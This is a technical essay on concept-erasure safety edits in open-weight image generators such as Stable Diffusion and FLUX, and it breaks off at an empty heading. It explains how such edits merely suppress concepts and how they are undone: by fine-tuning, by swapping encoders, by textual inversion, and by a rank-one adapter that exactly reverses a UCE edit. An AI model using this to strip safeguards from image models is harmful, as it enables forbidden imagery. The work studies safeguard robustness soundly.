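# Reversible safety edits in open-weight image generators, and the case for verifiable removal

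## How image generators work and where their safeguards sit

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some companies keep the network on their own servers and let customers send prompts to it. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Two well-known open-weight families are Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs. Black Forest Labs (2026) says that three open-weight models by its founding team have been downloaded more than 400 million times.

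Image generators can produce content that their developers do not want, such as explicit images, a living artist's style, or the face of a private person. Training a new model without such images is expensive, so researchers have worked on a cheaper method called concept erasure, which changes a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. However, someone can often restore the concept by training the edited model a little further. To see how this is possible, one needs to know how the model makes a picture.

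### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a type of network that makes pictures by removing noise. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the approach could produce high-quality images, and its version is still the easiest to follow.

Training starts by ruining pictures. Take a photograph of a windmill, mix a little random noise into every pixel, then a little more, and keep going for a thousand steps. The network learns nothing at this stage, since the developers fix in advance how much noise each step adds. On the schedule that Ho and colleagues chose, less than one percent of the photograph's original strength survives to the end. A single formula also gives the picture at any step t directly:

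x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the clean photograph, ε is the random noise, and a_t is a number that falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last.

The network receives the noisy picture x_t and the step number t, and outputs an estimate of the noise ε. Training adjusts the weights, the many numbers inside the network that determine its output, to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. Anyone who has the noisy picture and knows the noise can work out the clean picture from the formula, so a good estimate of the noise also gives a good estimate of the clean picture. The network can only separate the noise from a windmill if its weights encode something about what windmills look like.

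Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. The program gets the network's estimate of the noise, subtracts a scaled portion of it, adds a small amount of fresh noise, and passes the result back to the network with the next step number. Ho and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each picture. The windmill emerges gradually from these small corrections, which all come from the same set of weights.

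Running diffusion on every pixel is slow. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models takes 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. They used an autoencoder, in which one network, the encoder, compresses a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and another, the decoder, expands it again. Diffusion takes place on the latent, and the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in one pass. Stable Diffusion follows this design. In their text-to-image model, the latent has one position for every 64 pixels. The network that predicts the noise, or denoiser, is a U-Net, which consists mostly of convolutional layers.

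### How text steers the picture

To draw what the prompt describes, the denoiser relies on a second network, the text encoder, which converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or fragment of a word. According to Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, the first versions of Stable Diffusion use the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images so that a description and a matching picture have similar vectors. Stability AI kept that encoder frozen while training the denoiser.

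The vectors reach the picture through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Each position in the half-finished picture supplies a query (a row of Q), and each text vector supplies a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). Three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, produce them. The product of a query and a key is a score for how relevant that word is to that position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the position then receives a blend of the values in those shares. With the prompt "a windmill under a cloudy sky", a patch in the middle of the canvas might take most of its text input from "windmill" and a patch near the top from "cloudy". *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) describes the result as a soft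 alignment between parts of the prompt and regions of the image. Since every word has to pass through W_K and W_V to affect the picture, those two matrices are an obvious place to edit for anyone who wants a word to lose its effect.

Cross-attention by itself steers rather weakly, and most systems add a trick on top. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed training one network to predict noise both with and without a prompt, which takes nothing more than blanking out the prompt at random for a fraction of the training examples. At each step of generation the program then asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference. In the notation of *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), slightly simplified:

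guided prediction = ε(no prompt) + s · [ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

The number s is the guidance strength. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prompted prediction. Suppose that at one position the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At s = 5 the guided prediction is 0.7, much higher than either. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but reduces variety. When Rombach and colleagues added guidance to their text-to-image model, its FID, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, fell from 23.31 to 12.63. *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted guidance.

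The bracketed difference measures what the word "windmill" adds to the picture at that step. If an erasure edit makes the prediction for "windmill" equal to the prediction for no prompt, the difference is zero, and no guidance strength can amplify it.

Newer open models keep this outline but replace several of the parts. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes Stable Diffusion 3, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity ε − x_0, the direction from image to noise, and a program can follow a straight path in fewer, larger steps. Simple algebra converts a velocity prediction into a noise prediction, so researchers often still call these systems diffusion models, as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does. A transformer also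 replaces the U-Net. Pieces of text and pieces of image enter one shared attention operation, so information flows both ways between them. Black Forest Labs built FLUX.1, released in August 2024, on the same principles, according to the company's paper, *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025). The company had not published full technical documentation, so Greenberg reconstructed the architecture from its public code. He found two text encoders, CLIP and Google's T5, and a guidance strength that the network takes as an additional input. An edit written for an older model's cross-attention matrices cannot carry over to such a network unchanged.

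### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

The matrices above are made up of weights, and a released model is mostly a file of them. FLUX.2 [dev], which Black Forest Labs (2025) published in November of that year, has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The procedure is the one above (add noise, predict it, reduce the error), but it starts from trained weights instead of random ones, so it needs far less data. A model that can already draw sails, brickwork and daylight needs only a handful of photographs to learn one particular windmill. *The Big Data Myth* (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ten real photographs and used the result to produce training images for object-detection systems. Researchers call fine-tuning personalisation when the new material is a specific person, pet,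 product or style.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. A method that requires fewer resources leaves the original weights alone and learns a low-rank update, which is a change to a matrix defined by far fewer numbers than the matrix contains. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries, but multiplying a column of 1,000 numbers by a row of 1,000 numbers produces a matrix of that size from only 2,000 numbers. A low-rank update is the sum of a few such products. It can change the matrix in only a few directions, but this is usually enough to teach a style or an object.

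A file of these columns and rows is called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Flowith, a software vendor, says an adapter for FLUX.2 is typically 50 to 200 megabytes, well under one percent of the 64 gigabytes. The user loads the adapter alongside the original model and can remove it later. The uses Flowith lists are ordinary commercial ones: consistent characters, brand aesthetics, illustration styles, and better results in architecture or medical imaging.

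Greenberg lists ease of fine-tuning, along with open release and versatility, among the reasons the first versions of Stable Diffusion spread so quickly. Being easy to alter is a good part of an open model's appeal, so a developer who managed to prevent alteration would give up much of the reason for releasing one.

### Where the safeguards sit

A developer who wants to keep a model from producing certain pictures can act on the training data, on the weights, on the prompts and outputs, or on the terms of access.

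The first safeguard is filtering the training data. Before training Stable Diffusion 3 at full scale, Esser and colleagues used detection models to find and remove explicit images, reasoning that what a model trains on largely determines what it can do. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* also lists filtered training data first among its precautions. Only the developer controls this step, which is finished before anyone downloads the model. Someone with a copy cannot switch the filter off, because the copy contains only weights trained on the filtered data, but they can supply the missing images through fine-tuning. Outsiders have little means of checking how thorough the filtering was. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure*, last revised in June 2026, says only in general terms that the company takes steps to filter out harmful and illegal content, and the European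 Open Source AI Index, an independent catalogue, found no list of data sources for FLUX.2.

The next kind of safeguard is an edit to the model's weights, such as concept erasure. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) sort earlier methods by where they intervene. Most fine-tune the denoiser, some rewrite the cross-attention matrices by formula, and a few change the text encoder. Their own method changes only the first block of the CLIP encoder, and they report that the edited encoder also works in FLUX and in models that users have customised with adapters. They present this as a convenience, because developers can reuse the encoder as a light safety patch. It also makes the edit easy to undo, because the unedited CLIP encoder is public and can be swapped back in. Anyone who downloads the model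 can therefore decide whether to keep the developer's edit.

Prompt and output filters are programs separate from the image model. A prompt filter checks the text before generation starts, and an output filter checks the finished picture and blocks it if it appears to be forbidden. The cloud vendor immers.cloud mentions such filters alongside safety fine-tuning in *FLUX.2 dev*, its summary of the FLUX.2 release, but a vendor's page is weak evidence of how well either works. Filters can be effective on a company's own service because customers have no access to the machine that runs them. Someone who downloads a model controls that machine and can remove the filters. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* page, for a smaller model in the same family, tells users to add their own content filtering, abuse monitoring and access controls. This is sensible advice for a business building a product, but it doesn't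 stop a user who wants to make forbidden pictures.

The last safeguard is the set of rules imposed by whoever provides access. A hosting service can require accounts, keep logs, and ban customers who repeatedly try to evade the filters. Black Forest Labs offers FLUX.2 [dev] through several hosts, including Replicate and Cloudflare, but the model also runs on consumer graphics cards without a host. There, the only access rules are the licence terms. Visitors must share contact details, accept a non-commercial licence and acknowledge an acceptable use policy to download the files from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev* page on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. The licence still applies after the download, but the developer can try to enforce it only if it learns of a breach. Black Forest Labs concedes that people can run open-weight models without its oversight and modify them for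 unauthorised purposes, and that it can never withdraw every copy if a flaw is discovered later.

Users can skip a filter that ships beside the weights, because the generator works without it. Developers who wanted a safeguard in every copy of the model had to put it inside the weights. Training on filtered data does this, but only for a model that has not yet been trained. For an existing model, the affordable option was to edit the weights. Users receive the edited model as an ordinary weights file, and the same fine-tuning and adapters work on it.

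## The difference between suppressing a concept and removing it

A developer usually judges an erasure edit by comparing the model's images before and after it. For example, the prompt "windmill" used to produce a windmill and now produces a barn or an empty field. A model can pass this test either because it can no longer draw windmills or because it still can but no longer does so in response to that word. The likely outcome depends on what the erasure method trains the model to do.

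### The training target of Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). Researchers still compare newer methods with it, as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* did in October 2026.

The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. The method needs no photographs of windmills, because the frozen copy supplies the training targets. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, whereas ESD reverses it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. In slightly simpler notation:

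loss = average of ‖ ε_θ(x_t, c, t) − target ‖²

target = ε\*(x_t, t) − η · [ε\*(x_t, c, t) − ε\*(x_t, t)]

Here ε_θ is the prediction of the copy being trained, ε\* is the prediction of the frozen copy, c is the prompt for the concept being erased, and η sets how strongly the target points away from that concept. Terms without c are predictions made without a prompt.

Suppose again that at one position the frozen model predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the edited model learns to lower its prediction for the prompt "windmill" instead of raising it. Guidance amplifies this reversal. At a guidance strength of 5, if the prediction without a prompt is still 0.2, the result is 0.2 + 5 · (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.3, compared with 0.7 from the original model.

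The loss covers many noisy images and every denoising step, but only the prompt or prompts the developer lists. It has no term for "post mill", for the Dutch word "windmolen", or for a description of a tower with four turning sails. The edit will probably affect some of these too, because all prompts pass through the same weights, but only as a side effect. *CRCE* (2025) describes ESD's main limitation as targeting one concept without accounting for words related to it in meaning.

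ESD has two versions, which train different layers. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, and *FlowErase-RL* describes it as suited to concepts tied to a prompt, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers and is meant for content that the developer wants gone whatever the prompt. Both versions use the same loss, however, so even ESD-u learns only from the listed prompts.

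The loss also doesn't penalize the network for keeping the ability to generate windmills. A network must still compute the windmill direction in some form to predict its exact reverse. Training may produce a cruder solution, but a model that kept everything it had learned about windmills and flipped a sign would achieve the lowest possible loss.

*M-ErasureBench* (2026) tested erased models with inputs other than text. In one test, the evaluators took pictures of an erased object, computed starting noise that would reproduce them, and gave that noise to the erased model with an empty prompt. When the evaluators had access to the model's weights, they recovered the object more than half the time in nearly all categories. This test helps the model considerably, because noise computed from a picture of a truck carries information about that truck. But the erased models were still able to use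 that information, and an edit that only changes the response to the word "truck" has no effect when the word is absent.

### A condition on prompts, and the trouble with zero

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, put the usual aim of erasure into a formula:

for every c in C_target: supp(p_θ(x | c)) ∩ X_target = ∅

C_target is the list of prompts the developer targets, and X_target is the set of forbidden pictures. The term p_θ(x | c) is the probability that a model with weights θ generates picture x when given prompt c. Its support, written supp, is roughly the set of all pictures the model could generate for that prompt. The condition means that the model cannot produce a forbidden picture for any targeted prompt.

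Liu and Zhang point out that the condition covers only the prompts in C_target, so a model could meet it in full and still draw a perfect windmill for an unlisted phrase. They call this conditional suppression.

Taken literally, though, the condition is also too strict for any real generator to meet. A diffusion model starts from random noise, and many programs add more at every step. Gaussian noise can take any value, however unlikely, so every possible latent, including those that decode to windmills, has some sequence of noise that leads to it. If a program added no fresh noise and took infinitely small steps, then under mild mathematical conditions every latent would still have exactly one starting noise that leads to it. The support is therefore everything the decoder can draw, both for an erased model and for one that has never seen a windmill.

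A much simpler generator has the same property. A program that colours each pixel of a 10-by-10 grid black or white by tossing a coin will draw any particular icon, such as a tiny windmill, about once in 10³⁰ attempts. That small chance doesn't mean the program contains the concept of a windmill.

The same problem affects a test based on starting noise. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) reports that for every image of an erased concept, one can find many starting points from which the erased model produces that concept, and suggests that full erasure may be intractable. Given the argument above, it is not surprising that such starting points exist, so the important question is how likely they are. The paper's supplement compares noise samples with negative log-likelihoods of about 24,000 and about 80 million. Random draws give roughly 23,000 for a latent of 16,384 numbers, the size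 that early Stable Diffusion models use, so the first is ordinary noise and the second would never turn up by chance.

Liu and Zhang's Proposition 1 concerns an erased model that gives forbidden pictures zero probability for every targeted prompt. If some small change to the weights, together with some change to the prompt, makes that probability greater than zero, they conclude that the concept "is not genuinely removed". This is largely a definition, since they have no separate account of genuine removal from which it could follow. They also don't say how small a small change is, and if "greater than zero" is taken literally, every generator fails, including the coin-tossing program. They are right that removal should survive small changes to the weights as well as to the wording, but their test needs numbers in place of "zero" and "small".

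The first of these is a threshold τ:

for every c in C_target: p_θ(x in X_target | c) ≤ τ

A tester can check this condition, at least roughly. If 1,000 generated pictures contain no windmill, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, a service that handles a million such prompts a day would still produce 3,000 windmills daily, so the right threshold depends on the use and on how harmful one picture is. The test also needs a baseline, because image classifiers make mistakes and a stray windmill can appear behind a field of tulips. *TRACE* (2025), another attempt to define erasure formally, pairs the erased word with a neutral substitute token. This suggests using the neutral token as the baseline, so that the erased word should produce windmills no more often than the token does.

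### Removal as the loss of a head start

A threshold avoids requiring a rate of exactly zero, but even a very low rate describes only the edited model's output for certain prompts. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use other prompts and change the weights, so a useful definition for such models has to describe what remains in the weights.

Suppression, then, is erasure that stops a concept from appearing under ordinary use while the ability to produce it stays in the weights. Removal is erasure after which the weights give no useful head start in producing the concept again. One can measure a head start by the recovery cost, meaning the data, computation and outside knowledge needed to bring the concept back to a stated level. Write K(θ, q) for the cost of getting from weights θ to windmills of quality q. Removal then requires

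K(θ_edited, q) ≈ K(θ_never, q)

where θ_never stands for a comparable model that never saw a windmill. (Finding such a model is a problem of its own.) If the cost on the left is far lower, the edit was suppression.

Suppose a model that has never seen a windmill needs 200 photographs to learn to draw one well. If the edited model needs 10, most of the ability has survived. If it needs 190, a trace remains, but it is of little use. The word "useful" in the definition covers this second case. It also makes removal a matter of degree, which neither Liu and Zhang's condition nor their proposition allows.

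Under this definition, a model's pictures can disprove removal but cannot prove it. If an edited model draws a windmill after a slight change of wording, it clearly has a head start. If it draws none for any prompt that a tester tries, it may still have a head start that a little fine-tuning would reveal. Liu and Zhang tested for this by fine-tuning erased models, and got the concepts back.

Researchers studying language models have drawn much the same distinction. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that a model can appear to have forgotten its data by the usual measures, such as accuracy, yet return to its original behaviour after minimal fine-tuning. They conclude that the information was suppressed rather than erased. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) comes close to quantifying the head start with a measure called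 relearning convergence delay, which uses changes in both the weights and the predictions to assess the risk that someone could recover the forgotten data. The measure does not establish how much delay is enough.

### Avoidance and destruction

Researchers can also look for a model's leftover ability without fine-tuning it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind and covers seven erasure methods, 13 concepts and more than 100,000 generated pictures.

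An edit might erase a concept in one of two ways. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the image, so the model produces something else, though it may still be able to draw the concept. In destruction-based removal, the steering still works, but the edit has made the model unlikely to generate the concept. If the erased concept is windmills, a prompt for one still steers the model toward a windmill, but the model can't produce it and generates something similar, perhaps a lighthouse.

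By Bayes' rule, the probability of picture x given prompt c is proportional to p(x) · p(c | x), where p(x) is how likely the model is to draw x without a prompt and p(c | x) is how well the prompt fits the picture. Avoidance changes p(c | x), while destruction lowers p(x). ESD's loss acts directly only on the prompted prediction, so one would expect it to produce avoidance.

Lu and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase ten objects, including a church, a parachute and a French horn, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. They tested the two versions of ESD, along with UCE and RECE, which rewrite the cross-attention matrices by formula. They also tested gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at the concept. The task-vector method fine-tunes a model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original weights in the opposite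 direction. STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and trains the model against them.

They then probed each edited model in several ways. Textual inversion searches for an artificial word, in the form of a vector, that makes the model draw the concept. In diffusion completion, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finishes the picture. The noise probe adds extra noise during generation so that the picture can deviate further from its usual path. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the same percentage for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

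| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual inversion | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Noise probe | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
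| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven look successful on ordinary prompts, with rates below 5 percent. They differ sharply in the other columns, where UCE and ESD-x fail almost everywhere. Textual inversion raises UCE's rate to 71 percent, not far below the 78 percent that the unedited model scored in the completion test.

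Some methods look strong on one probe and weak on another. A second kind of prompt search raised RECE's rate to only 7.2 percent, but textual inversion raised it to 58.2 percent. STEREO, which trains against prompts found by search, did well against both searches, but its rate rose to 21.2 percent with ten steps of help from the original model. A developer who ran only the test that resembled the training would have missed this weakness.

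The noise results bear on the question of thresholds. With a standard sampler that adds no randomness after the start, the ESD and UCE models drew the erased concept close to 0 percent of the time. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues also tried two settings that add fresh noise at each step, and the rates rose to between 13 and 21 percent. Both are ordinary settings, not attacks, and a user might choose one for reasons unrelated to the erased concept. The noise probe goes further, but the team ran it several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept, so some of its success comes from having more chances.

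The appendix also sketches a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that traces of the concept remain in the model, but the conclusion would hold without that assumption, because every output has a probability above zero when noise is added at every step. Liu and Zhang's condition fails for the same reason. The evidence here therefore comes from the measured rates rather than the proof.

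The NeurIPS version of the study adds another probe, which Lu and colleagues describe on their project page. They train a small classifier to recognise the concept in unfinished pictures and use it to steer each step towards the concept. If the figures in Papernotes' machine-written summary, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, are right, the classifier and the noise together brought UCE to 75.6 percent and STEREO to 20.3 percent, while gradient ascent stayed at 4.1 percent.

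All these probes except the noise bring in outside knowledge. A classifier trained on churches contains information about churches, and so does a picture that the original model has started. A search over input vectors might create the concept from general drawing ability instead of finding a remnant of it. Gradient ascent offers a partial check, because the model edited that way got the same help as the others and produced almost nothing. The help alone therefore isn't enough to make any edited model draw a church.

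But it isn't a clean check, because gradient ascent also damaged the model's ability to draw other things. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52 percent of that model's pictures, against 75 percent for UCE. STEREO scored about as low as gradient ascent, and the task-vector method fell between them and UCE. Across the seven methods, those that resisted the probes best tended to do the most harm to unrelated concepts. Some of their resistance may just be a general loss of ability. But that surely doesn't explain all of it, since a model that still draws about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably and almost never draws the target has lost something specific to the target.

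In a last test, Lu and colleagues examined what the models drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. Models erased with gradient ascent or the task-vector method moved away from the concept gradually and often settled on one consistent replacement, as expected if the concept had been destroyed. The ESD models changed more abruptly and drew varied substitutes. Lu and colleagues admit that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

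They conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence for this is strong for UCE and ESD. The evidence that gradient ascent or STEREO achieves removal is much weaker, because none of the probes changes the weights. A model could have a low rate on all of them and still have a large head start in fine-tuning. Destruction in their sense doesn't guarantee that this head start is lost, either. Windmills are already rare in unprompted pictures. An edit that cut their frequency from one in ten thousand to one in a million would lower p(x) a hundredfold, but the model might still need only a few photographs to relearn them.

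### Three hard cases

A model that draws no windmill for "windmill" but a good one for "post mill" meets Liu and Zhang's condition, with a threshold in place of the zero, as long as "post mill" is not on the list. By the head-start definition, the concept has not been removed, since producing it again takes only one change of wording. It is doubtful whether the edit even counts as suppression, because if people use "post mill" in everyday prompts, the developer has suppressed only a word and the concept still appears under ordinary use.

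Newer benchmarks try to cover such cases. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) scores prompts in other languages separately, and *EMMA* (2026) includes prompts that describe a concept without naming it. Four native English speakers checked whether 94 of these descriptions conveyed the intended concept. Their accuracy was 91 percent for short descriptions and 93 percent for long ones, but only 80 percent for art styles. A style is hard to describe without a name, so for some prompts it will always be unclear whether the model failed to produce the concept or the prompt failed to describe it.

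In the second case, someone gives the model a photograph of a windmill with the middle blanked out, and the model fills in the gap. Liu and Zhang's condition doesn't cover this because the condition is on text, while most of the information here comes from the photograph. Whether the result shows leftover ability depends on what the photograph still shows. A model never trained on windmills could probably use symmetry to draw a missing sail if the other three and the stump of the fourth were visible. If only a bare tower were visible, nothing in the photograph would lead it to add sails.

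Lu and colleagues ran this test too. The task-vector model, which resisted textual inversion, filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. This is limited evidence that the model retained the concept, because the swirls around the gap show the style and a model can continue a pattern without having learned whose it is. The classifier scores, which range from 62 to 69 percent across all seven methods, are also hard to use because the classifier saw the entire picture, most of which was the original photograph. A separate score measures how well the filled-in part alone matches the concept's name, with lower scores indicating better removal. The unedited model gets 29.5, gradient ascent 24.8 and ESD-u 23.9. By this measure ESD-u, a supposed case of avoidance, did slightly better than gradient ascent, the method that comes closest to destruction. Under the head-start definition,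 each model should be compared with how well a model that never saw the concept would fill the same gap.

In the third and most awkward case, a developer erases unicorns but leaves horses and horns, and a user asks for a white horse with a single horn on its forehead. Under Liu and Zhang's proposition, the resulting picture shows that the unicorn was never removed. But a model trained without any images of unicorns could draw the same picture, so under the head-start definition the removal may be complete. The second answer seems right as a description of the weights. It also means that even successful removal may not stop users from getting the picture.

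Removing a concept's parts as well would make the model worse at other things, and it isn't clear where to stop. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also remove Edvard Munch's, and say that current methods can't control this anyway. To prevent unicorns permanently, the developer would have to make the model worse at horses or at horns, and few users would accept either. The face of a private person is different, because no short combination of permitted words specifies it. A model that retained nothing of the face would need photographs of that person to learn it.

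## Why a small change to the weights can undo an erasure

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) did worse than the other six methods on most of the probes that Lu and colleagues ran. It is also the easiest erasure method to analyze, because it calculates the edit from one formula instead of training the model. The formula shows exactly what the edit changes and what it leaves alone.

### The formula behind UCE

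*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) changes only the cross-attention matrices W_K and W_V. The developer lists the concepts to erase, a replacement for each, and some concepts to preserve. The replacement might be "art" for an artist's name or "barn" for "windmill".

Take one of these matrices, W₀, and write c for the text vector of "windmill". UCE looks for a new matrix W that treats "windmill" as the old matrix treated "barn", and that treats every preserved concept p as before. It does this by making the following sum as small as possible:

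‖W·c − v\*‖² + Σ ‖W·p − W₀·p‖²

Here v\* is the old matrix's output for "barn", and Σ adds up the errors over all the preserved concepts. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, report that a program finds the solution in a few seconds, while methods that train can take minutes or hours. In a supplement to that paper, Zhang (2026) rewrites the solution for a single erased concept as a correction to the old matrix:

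W = W₀ + (v\* − W₀c) · cᵀN⁻¹

N is the sum of the outer products ccᵀ and ppᵀ for all the listed concepts. (The outer product of a vector with itself is a square grid that holds the product of every pair of its numbers.) The column v\* − W₀c is the difference between the output the developer wants and the output the old matrix gives. Multiplying the row cᵀN⁻¹ by a word's text vector gives a single number, the share of the correction that the word receives. A column times a row is a rank-one update, the simplest kind of low-rank update.

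### A matrix small enough to check by hand

Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to follow the algebra. Write a matrix row by row, with a slash between the rows, and let the original be

W₀ = (3, 0 / 0, 2)

Let "windmill" have the vector c = (1, 0) and "barn" the vector p = (0.6, 0.8). The original outputs are then (3, 0) for "windmill" and (1.8, 1.6) for "barn". The developer wants "windmill" to give the same output as "barn", so v\* = (1.8, 1.6). The developer also puts "barn" on the list of concepts to preserve.

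The outer products add up to N = (1.36, 0.48 / 0.48, 0.64). The inverse is (1, −0.75 / −0.75, 2.125), and multiplying it by cᵀ picks out its first row, (1, −0.75). For "windmill" this row gives 1, so the word receives the whole correction. For "barn" it gives 0.6 − 0.75 · 0.8 = 0, so "barn" receives none, even though the two vectors point in fairly similar directions. The column is (1.8, 1.6) − (3, 0) = (−1.2, 1.6). Multiplying column by row gives the update, and adding the update to W₀ gives the edited matrix:

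update = (−1.2, 0.9 / 1.6, −1.2)

W = (1.8, 0.9 / 1.6, 0.8)

Both words now produce (1.8, 1.6). Subtracting the same update from W restores W₀ exactly.

For a matrix with 320 rows and 768 columns, one of the sizes in early Stable Diffusion models, the update's column has 320 numbers and its row has 768. That makes 1,088 numbers, compared with 245,760 in the matrix. The update has the same form as a LoRA adapter, so a rank-one adapter could hold the exact reverse of the edit.

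Each additional erased concept adds one column and one row. Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists at once, and storing that change for a matrix of this size takes at most 108,800 numbers, less than half as many as the matrix holds. The model's FID rose only from 14.49 to 15.09. With 500 artists it rose to 72.40, so the edits that left the model usable were also the compact ones. Some later methods are low-rank by design. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), one of these, MACE, trains a LoRA adapter for each concept and fuses up to 100 of them into the model.

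In the example, N has an inverse because two different vectors span a two-dimensional space. In practice, a few dozen concepts cannot span 768 dimensions, so N has no inverse. *Erasing Concepts* (Bui, 2025) lists this among the drawbacks of such methods. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a third term in the sum that guarantees an inverse and also helps to preserve other concepts. A penalty on the distance between W and W₀ has this effect because it adds a small number to each diagonal entry of N. If that number is 0.1 in the example, the update still has rank one, but "windmill" receives 87 percent of the correction and "barn", which should not change, receives 7 percent.

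Erasing a concept can also degrade preserved concepts whose vectors overlap with the erased one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the disturbance grows with this overlap, measured after N has rescaled the vectors. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using UCE to erase "chain saw" lowered a classifier's accuracy on nine other objects by 0.6 percentage points, but erasing "church" lowered it by 15.1. With their own method, which requires the update to be exactly zero for every preserved vector, the losses were 0.3 and 6.1 points. In the two-by-two example, both methods give the same matrix.

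### The edit changes where the word points

UCE edits only some matrices in the cross-attention layers, and the rest of the U-Net keeps its old weights. A cross-attention layer's output goes to later layers, which help draw the image. Before the edit, those layers received (3, 0) for "windmill" and helped draw a tower with sails. Now they receive (1.8, 1.6) and help draw a barn. If they received (3, 0) again in the same unfinished picture, they would respond as they did before.

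UCE generalises an earlier technique called TIME, which changes what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something out. For example, a developer can move "a pack of roses" towards "a pack of blue roses", so that roses come out blue by default. That edit gives no reason to think the model can no longer draw a red rose. UCE uses the same kind of algebra to erase an artist's style and to make the word "doctor" produce a more even mix of people. The formula only changes what the model associates with words, although Gandikota and colleagues describe editing weights as a way to remove knowledge of unwanted concepts from the model.

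UCE's failure to erase golf balls shows that the model could still draw them after the edit. A classifier recognised a golf ball in 56 percent of the edited model's pictures, compared with an average of 7.8 percent over ten erased objects. Zhang traced this to the released code, which edits only the vector for the last piece of a phrase. The replacement for "golf ball" was "sphere", but the edit left "golf" in place, so the model received something like "golf sphere" and often drew a golf ball anyway. Editing every word in the phrase largely fixed the problem.

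Zhang and colleagues' tests on FLUX are even clearer. They applied their method to the embedding layers of the text encoders, which come before the image network. On average, a classifier recognised the ten objects in 90.6 percent of the original model's pictures and 1.0 percent of the edited model's. This is almost perfect erasure by the usual measure, but the image network's weights had not changed.

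The dimensions of the matrices also help explain why textual inversion, the search for an artificial word, brought the erased concepts back so often under UCE. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 320 has many inputs for each output. A rank-one update will almost never make an output unreachable, so some artificial word still produces the old value for "windmill". The same word has to work in every cross-attention layer, and each layer has its own matrices, so a search will usually find only an approximate match, but that is often enough for a recognisable picture.

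### What the edit loses

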